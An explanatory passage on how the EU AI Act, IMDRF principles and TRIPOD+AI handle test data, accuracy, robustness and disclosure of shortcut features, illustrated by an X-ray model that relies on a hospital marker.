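Nessler and colleagues objected to the phrase "sufficiently representative" in the draft EU AI Act. They consider it meaningless for a test set unless the testers draw the cases at random from a defined distribution after training, which Article 10 still does not require. The Act mentions independence in testing only in its definition of testing data, and does not define the term.

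Article 9 of the Act comes closer to what they want. It requires developers to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", then test a high-risk system against them before it goes on the market. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify numbers for them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings and, where appropriate, be protected against inputs designed to cause mistakes. A program that fails when a hospital reorganises its X-ray department is arguably not resilient in this sense. But the article doesn't specify a test that would reveal the problem, and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal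 shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to a rule about a model's reasons. It requires the instructions to state any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy and, where applicable, how the system can help explain its output. Developers who had discovered that their program relied on the mark would have to warn hospitals about it. If they had never checked, the duty would depend on whether the problem was foreseeable. It would be hard to argue that it was unforeseeable after the published cases of models relying on hospital tags and markers on X-rays.

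The IMDRF's principles are only guidance, but they go further on test data by calling for independent test sets and external validation. They do not call for a specific test of which features a model uses. An earlier version, which the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021, lists "potential confounding factors" among the things to consider when planning a test. A developer who followed that advice would compare the model's results on films with and without the mark.

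TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers report, not how they should build or test a model. A study with only an internal test set can follow it completely if the researchers describe the test properly. They also have to define the predictors, meaning the information the model receives. For a model built from a table of blood tests and symptoms, this at least shows readers which features were available. But when a model reads X-rays, the predictor is the whole film, including the mark in the corner, even if the researchers haven't noticed it.
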